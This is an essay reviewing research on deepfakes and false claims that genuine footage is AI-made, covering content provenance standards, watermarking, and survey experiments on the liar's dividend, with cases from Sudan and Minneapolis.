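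Gregory also wants documenters to prepare for denials in advance. In *Fortify the Truth*, published in the Journal of Human Rights Practice, Gregory (2023) followed a human rights video from filming to preservation. He argued that guidance on filming must now take account of deepfakes and of tools that record a file's origin. He welcomed the growth of open-source investigation, in which people jointly check footage against public information, but warned that the same forensic habit can subject witnesses to excessive scrutiny. He also thought communities should control the new systems that preserve their footage.

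For careful archiving, Dashti advises investigators to keep the original file apart from any edited copy and to compute the original's hash before analysing it. They should also record every use of AI to sharpen, translate or clean up the material and, if they run a detector, its version, its settings and the exact file they gave it. A professional team can do this routinely, but it gives a volunteer with a phone more to do. Following this advice makes denials easier to answer but leaves most of the work with the documenter.

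### The trouble with signed footage

Provenance technology could automate part of that work. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program creates the signed record itself, and any later tampering is detectable. WITNESS was early to this idea, releasing an app called InformaCam in 2013 with the Guardian Project, a group that builds privacy software. The app collected metadata and signed photos and videos as people took them. A video of a staged killing could still carry a valid signature, however. As Dashti notes, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record, but it can't show that the signer is trustworthy or that the scene was what it appeared to be.

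The more serious difficulty concerns people who don't sign their footage. Gabriela Ivens and Gregory examined it in WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019), which drew on 21 interviews and set out 14 dilemmas. One example was Amber Authenticate, a tool that worked mainly with US police forces to authenticate body-camera footage. A protester who filmed the same incident as an officer had no such tool, so the officer's video would look more trustworthy. Other witnesses have phones that are too old for such tools, or poor internet and GPS connections. Some use disposable phones, or don't realise in time that they are filming something important. WITNESS also warned that being caught with a verification app on one's phone could be dangerous.

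As more people sign their clips, witnesses who don't sign can become less credible, even though they have done nothing differently. Suppose there are 100 genuine clips and 20 fakes, and none of the fakes has a valid signature. If 10 of the genuine clips are signed, the unsigned ones consist of 90 genuine clips and 20 fakes, so an unsigned clip is 82% likely to be genuine. If 90 are signed, the unsigned ones consist of 10 genuine clips and 20 fakes, and the likelihood falls to 33%.

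Gregory argues that provenance systems should record how people made a piece of media, not who made it. He told the Senate that these systems should not collect personal data by default and should let people remove sensitive details, because governments could otherwise use them for surveillance. He said the law might require disclosure of AI-generated content in certain cases, but provenance for footage made without AI "should always be opt-in". He wanted to avoid both "implied truth" and "implied falsehood", as when a citizen journalist loses credibility for not using the tools while a foreign state broadcaster gains it by using them, however unreliable its journalism.

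These rules would protect witnesses from compulsion and from some kinds of exposure, but viewers could still draw the inference in the arithmetic above, even if signing is voluntary. Dashti's better rule for that problem is that judges should ask whether this particular witness could reasonably have had a credential. If the footage is old, reposted or from a war zone, a missing credential should normally carry no weight. Judges can follow this rule, but people scrolling through a feed probably won't.

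Recording how footage was made but not who made it also causes problems in court. Dashti wants judges to ask who signed a file and whether they can trust that signer. An app or a phone manufacturer can sign in place of the witness, which preserves the witness's anonymity. But a determined sceptic can then question the app, and the judges will still want to know where the footage came from.

### Where C2PA stands in 2026

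The standard reached version 2.4 in April 2026. Newsrooms, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok now use it, according to Tech Policy Press. Gregory's influence shows in its guiding principles, which, according to his thesis, cover privacy and anonymity and prioritize human rights activists with privacy concerns.

The records often fail to reach viewers. X removes C2PA data when people upload a file, and Ali found none left in the AI-generated images collected from the platform. In the podcast *Straight to Video*, Gregory made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Sora. Its videos carried C2PA data showing that AI had made them, but he said people wouldn't see this data when they watched the videos elsewhere, and the visible watermarks were easy to crop out.

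Much of this adoption helps people identify AI content, which is not what a witness with a real video needs. The witness benefits only if the phone signs the video during filming, the platform keeps the signature and the viewer can see it. For now, a court that receives the original file is more likely to benefit than the public. One benefit of these gaps is that viewers can't infer anything from a missing signature on X, so witnesses who post unsigned videos there don't yet look suspicious.

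### What developers and platforms could take on

Gregory thinks technology companies should share this burden with viewers and witnesses. He proposed a "pipeline of responsibility" that runs from the companies that build AI models, through those that turn the models into apps, to the platforms that spread the results. Developers would mark AI output in ways that software could read, and platforms would pass that information on.

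Someone who wants to deny a real video can claim that it came from an AI model that doesn't watermark its output. The video would be much harder to dismiss if every generator added a watermark, but Gregory noted that users of open-source models can remove an invisible watermark by deleting the line of code that adds it. He cited an estimate that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. Watermarking is incomplete even at large companies. Only 36 of the 200 OpenAI images in Ali's sample had the SynthID watermark, because the company began adding it partway through the week people posted them.

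Placing duties on platforms would help witnesses more directly. If a platform kept provenance data attached to uploads, documenters would not have to prove again what their phones had already recorded. Platforms also delete footage of atrocities under their content rules, sometimes before investigators have saved it. If they kept a sealed copy with its upload history, a prosecutor could still obtain the earliest version after the person who filmed it had lost the phone.

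## Whether calling real evidence fake works

Most officials who call a recording fake are speaking to the public, not to a court, and the denial works if enough people go on supporting them. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) published the first experiments on whether this happens. The three political scientists ran five online surveys between February 2021 and November 2022, with a total of 15,287 American adults.

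Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most participants read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched a clip instead. Participants then saw a response attributed to the politician. The researchers had written it, and they told participants so afterwards.

Four of the experiments compared two kinds of denial with silence. One appealed to general confusion. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* quotes its main line: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared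 with silence, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Denial | Date | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to confusion | February 2021 | +0.19 | No significant change |
| Blaming opponents | February 2021 | +0.15 | No significant change |
| Appeal to confusion | November 2022 | +0.24 | No significant change |
| Blaming opponents | November 2022 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

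A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would raise an average participant's support above that of about 58% of the people who were shown no response from the politician. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and were shown no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who were shown either denial.

Denials of video failed in three of four comparisons. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, and Schiff and colleagues could not determine its cause. Greater awareness of deepfakes may explain it, since the share of people who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8% by then. But partisan feeling may also have been stronger after an election, and the participants came from a different survey company. Only the first explanation would support the idea that awareness of AI makes denials work.

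The other video results don't prove that denial is useless against video. In February 2021 each video group had about 420 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.14 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The politician also called a written story false but called a video a deepfake, which implies that somebody made the effort to fabricate it. That accusation is less plausible, which may explain some of the gap between the text and video results.

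A denial can also raise support without changing what people believe. In three of the experiments, belief in the scandal did not change significantly. But when the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, 44% of readers who saw no response from the politician thought so, compared with 35 or 36% of those who saw a denial. Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the gains in support. When the politician blamed opponents for a written story, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party.

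### Newer tests with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) got a very different result for video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

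On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. The other scored 4.07 and 3.01. The claim also made people more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video, although for one politician it only brought them to about the midpoint of the scale, "undecided".

The comparison with an apology makes this result look stronger than it is. A politician who apologises for being drunk has confirmed the accusation, so the gap between the two responses combines any benefit of the deepfake claim with any harm from the confession. The belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. Without a group that got no response, there is no way to tell how much of the rest came from the claim and how much from the confession. The American experiments did have such a group for video, and the denial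 usually gained the politician nothing.

The accusation can also come from someone other than the person in the video. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, talking about climate policy. Some then read a fabricated fact-check calling the video a deepfake, while others read one saying only that it contained inaccurate claims.

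Both fact-checks made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, average credibility was 4.37 out of 7 with no fact-check and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. Support for the policy did not change. The main result is somewhat uncertain, because two groups that had seen identical material at that point also differed significantly from each other. Still, this experiment addresses Gregory's concern more directly than the others, since it measured trust in the recording rather than a politician's popularity.

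All of these experiments predate the releases of Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Schiff and colleagues had expected denials of video to do worse because people think video is hard to fake. If fewer people think so now, video may offer less protection than it did in 2021, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### From politicians' remarks to footage of abuse

The American experiments used short clips of public figures speaking. Viewers could often see the speaker's face and hear every word, and according to Grohmann and colleagues, half of the clips were already somewhat familiar to participants. By contrast, someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner may have a dark, shaky video of people nobody can identify. The finding that denial rarely works against video therefore applies least to the videos Gregory worries about.

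The experiments also measured a different harm from the one witnesses face. A politician's career depends on public support, while a witness needs an editor, an investigator or a foreign government to believe the footage and act on it. Schiff and colleagues found that denials didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but that is weak evidence about trust in an unknown person with a phone.

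A denial might work better or worse when the offence is severe. Viewers might demand more proof before they accept that the police killed someone, or they might find a denial of such footage outrageous. Schiff and colleagues leave this open. They also tested a single denial, whereas a government can repeat its version for weeks through the broadcasters it controls. However, one of their experiments suggested that a fact-check can cancel the benefit of a denial, although the benefit in that case was only 0.08 standard deviations.

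### Whether warnings make people doubt real video

Chesney and Citron's paradox predicts that people who hear about deepfakes will doubt authentic recordings even if nobody has disputed them. *Negative consequences of informing voters about deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments on the effect of telling people about deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues cite this work when describing the danger that people will distrust all content, authentic or not. There is similar evidence for written news. Hameleers and Marquart describe an experiment by Freeze and colleagues (2021) in which warnings about misinformation made articles less credible, whether or not the warnings were correct.

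A warning can look successful if researchers count only the fakes that people catch. Suppose viewers call 50% of fakes and 20% of real videos fake before a warning, and 60% and 30% after it. They catch more fakes, but the gap is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling real from fake. They have become more suspicious of all videos, and they disbelieve more honest witnesses. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish "truth discrimination", the ability to tell true from false, from "deception bias", a general tendency to see deception. They note that some of the most widely used measures against misinformation increase scepticism as well as reducing false beliefs. Gregory's lessons in what AI can and cannot do would have to improve truth discrimination without increasing deception bias.

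### Signs of AI or political loyalty in Sudan

Survey participants are told what to look at, so researchers have also studied how people respond to disputed recordings online. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, compared the most-liked comments on two posts on X about the war in Sudan. In the first, from March 2024, the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared an AI-generated recording in which the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. In the second, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him talking with other political figures was AI-generated.

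Ardol's denial failed with this audience. Of 105 comments, 91.4% rejected it and only two (1.9%) accepted it. Gould's fake did slightly better, with 82.1% of 106 comments distrusting the post and 9.4% trusting it.

Mohamed then sorted the reasons people gave for their distrust. For the fake recording, only 10.3% of the reasons concerned AI. Distrust of Gould made up 37%, and support for al-Burhan or the army another 15.1%. Another 16.4% came from people who seemed to accept the fake recording as real but objected to what Gould had written about it. One of them argued that the army was right to use the buildings mentioned in the recording.

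People paid more attention to technical signs when Ardol raised the subject of AI. The most common reason for rejecting his denial was that AI could not have made the recording, which accounted for 35.2% of the reasons given. One commenter pointed to the three-person conversation, the GPS device audible in the background and two overlapping voices. But politics mattered too. Another 23.4% of the reasons were demands that Ardol take responsibility for his words, and 16.4% concerned his bad reputation. Mohamed acknowledges that people may have rejected Ardol's excuse because they didn't support him, and may have come up with the technical arguments afterwards. Those arguments also relied on the limits of AI in 2023 and would be less convincing today.

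Comments are weak evidence of belief. People who post may be more political than those who only read, and the most-liked comments show only what was popular. We cannot tell from the figures how many Sudanese believed either recording.

A survey about Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the RSF leader whose voice recording experts later judged unlikely to be AI, suggests much wider doubt. Army supporters had spread the rumour that he was dead and that any evidence of his survival was fake. Mohamed reports that the Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest disbelieved it or were unsure. However, AI was just one of the explanations people had heard, along with claims that the man in the videos was a lookalike or Dagalo's twin.

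Political loyalty seems to explain the difference between the two cases better than skill at spotting AI does. Ardol was asking people to excuse an unpopular politician. But many people wanted the rumour of Dagalo's death to be true, and a third of those in the Beam Reports survey said they had been happy to hear it. Hameleers and Marquart's experiment is a counterexample, because the false fact-checks did the most damage among people who considered climate change urgent, who had the least political reason to doubt the video.

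### Minneapolis

In January 2026 federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. When genuine footage of him filmed 11 days before his death circulated online, ordinary users, including some who were sympathetic to him, dismissed it as AI. Sympathizers who thought the footage made him look bad had a reason to want it to be fake, just as many Sudanese had a reason to doubt that Dagalo was alive.

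This supports the part of Gregory's argument about audiences who use AI to deny what they would rather ignore. It also shows that such denial doesn't always favour the powerful, since here it came partly from people who sided with the man the agents had killed. The number of people persuaded is unknown.

The officials instead disputed what other videos showed, and nothing so far establishes that any of them blamed AI. Someone who disputes a video's meaning accepts that it is real but can argue, for example, that it leaves out what happened earlier. Proof that the file is authentic does not answer that argument, so neither a detector nor a signed record of its origin would have settled the dispute. Minneapolis is therefore a poor example of officials benefiting from the liar's dividend, since they could contest the footage without calling it fake.

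### Denial without AI

Officials were denying real evidence well before they could plausibly blame AI. Schiff and colleagues give two human rights examples from 2017. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report with the words "You can forge anything these days". Assad had an army and state media to protect him whether or not anyone believed him.

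The experiments give this objection some support. In one, Schiff and colleagues found that the appeal to confusion gained 0.06 standard deviations more support than a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Dutch experiment, accusing the real video of ordinary inaccuracy damaged it about as much as calling it a deepfake, and participants found the deepfake accusation less credible. The largest and most consistent gains in the American experiments were for denials of written reports, where AI video is irrelevant.

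Gregory accepts most of this, since he holds that AI worsens an existing distrust rather than creating it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks old denials disprove his argument, because a new excuse can do harm even if the old ones still work, particularly for clear audio or video that used to be hard to explain away.

But if AI makes distrust worse, denials that mention AI should work better than those that don't, or all denials should work better than they did before people knew about deepfakes. The experiments have not shown that mentioning AI makes a denial more effective. Schiff and colleagues suggest that a climate of misinformation may have made plain denials more effective too, but they had no data from earlier years to test this. Researchers could test AI's effect directly by showing people the same phone footage of an abuse and varying the official response between silence,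 a claim that the scene was staged, and a claim that AI made it. Until someone runs that test, Gregory's answer explains why AI could make denials more effective, but not by how much.

### Whether the fakes do more harm

Even if false denials work, AI-generated falsehoods may be the bigger problem. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in *What's the harm?* (5 October 2026) that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. The number of its published fact-checks involving suspected AI content rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025, according to *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025).

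Many of these fakes may do little damage. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a project with the University of Westminster, researchers assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 46 (41.1%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none. The items were not a representative sample, and the ratings measure potential harm, not actual harm.

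A fake can also hurt its target even if the target debunks it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Some of the Americans saw a manipulated video in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol. Such videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. In the same year, Schiff and colleagues found that politicians gained nothing detectable by calling a real video a deepfake. The two experiments measured different things, but at that time there was stronger evidence that fakes hurt politicians than that calling real videos fake helped them.

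Full Fact's figures don't show which problem is larger, because they count AI falsehoods but not real recordings that people wrongly call AI. A fact-checker would also miss most of the harm if a false denial led an editor to drop a genuine video. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact found misleading use of genuine information, an older form of deception, to be more common than outright fabrication.

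Gregory's position doesn't depend on denial being the greater harm. A rise in fakes should also make real footage easier to deny, as he says one AI-enhanced image did in Minneapolis. Even a few fakes may be enough. Mohamed found that AI-generated disinformation was still limited in Sudan, but people there were already dismissing recordings they disliked as AI-generated.
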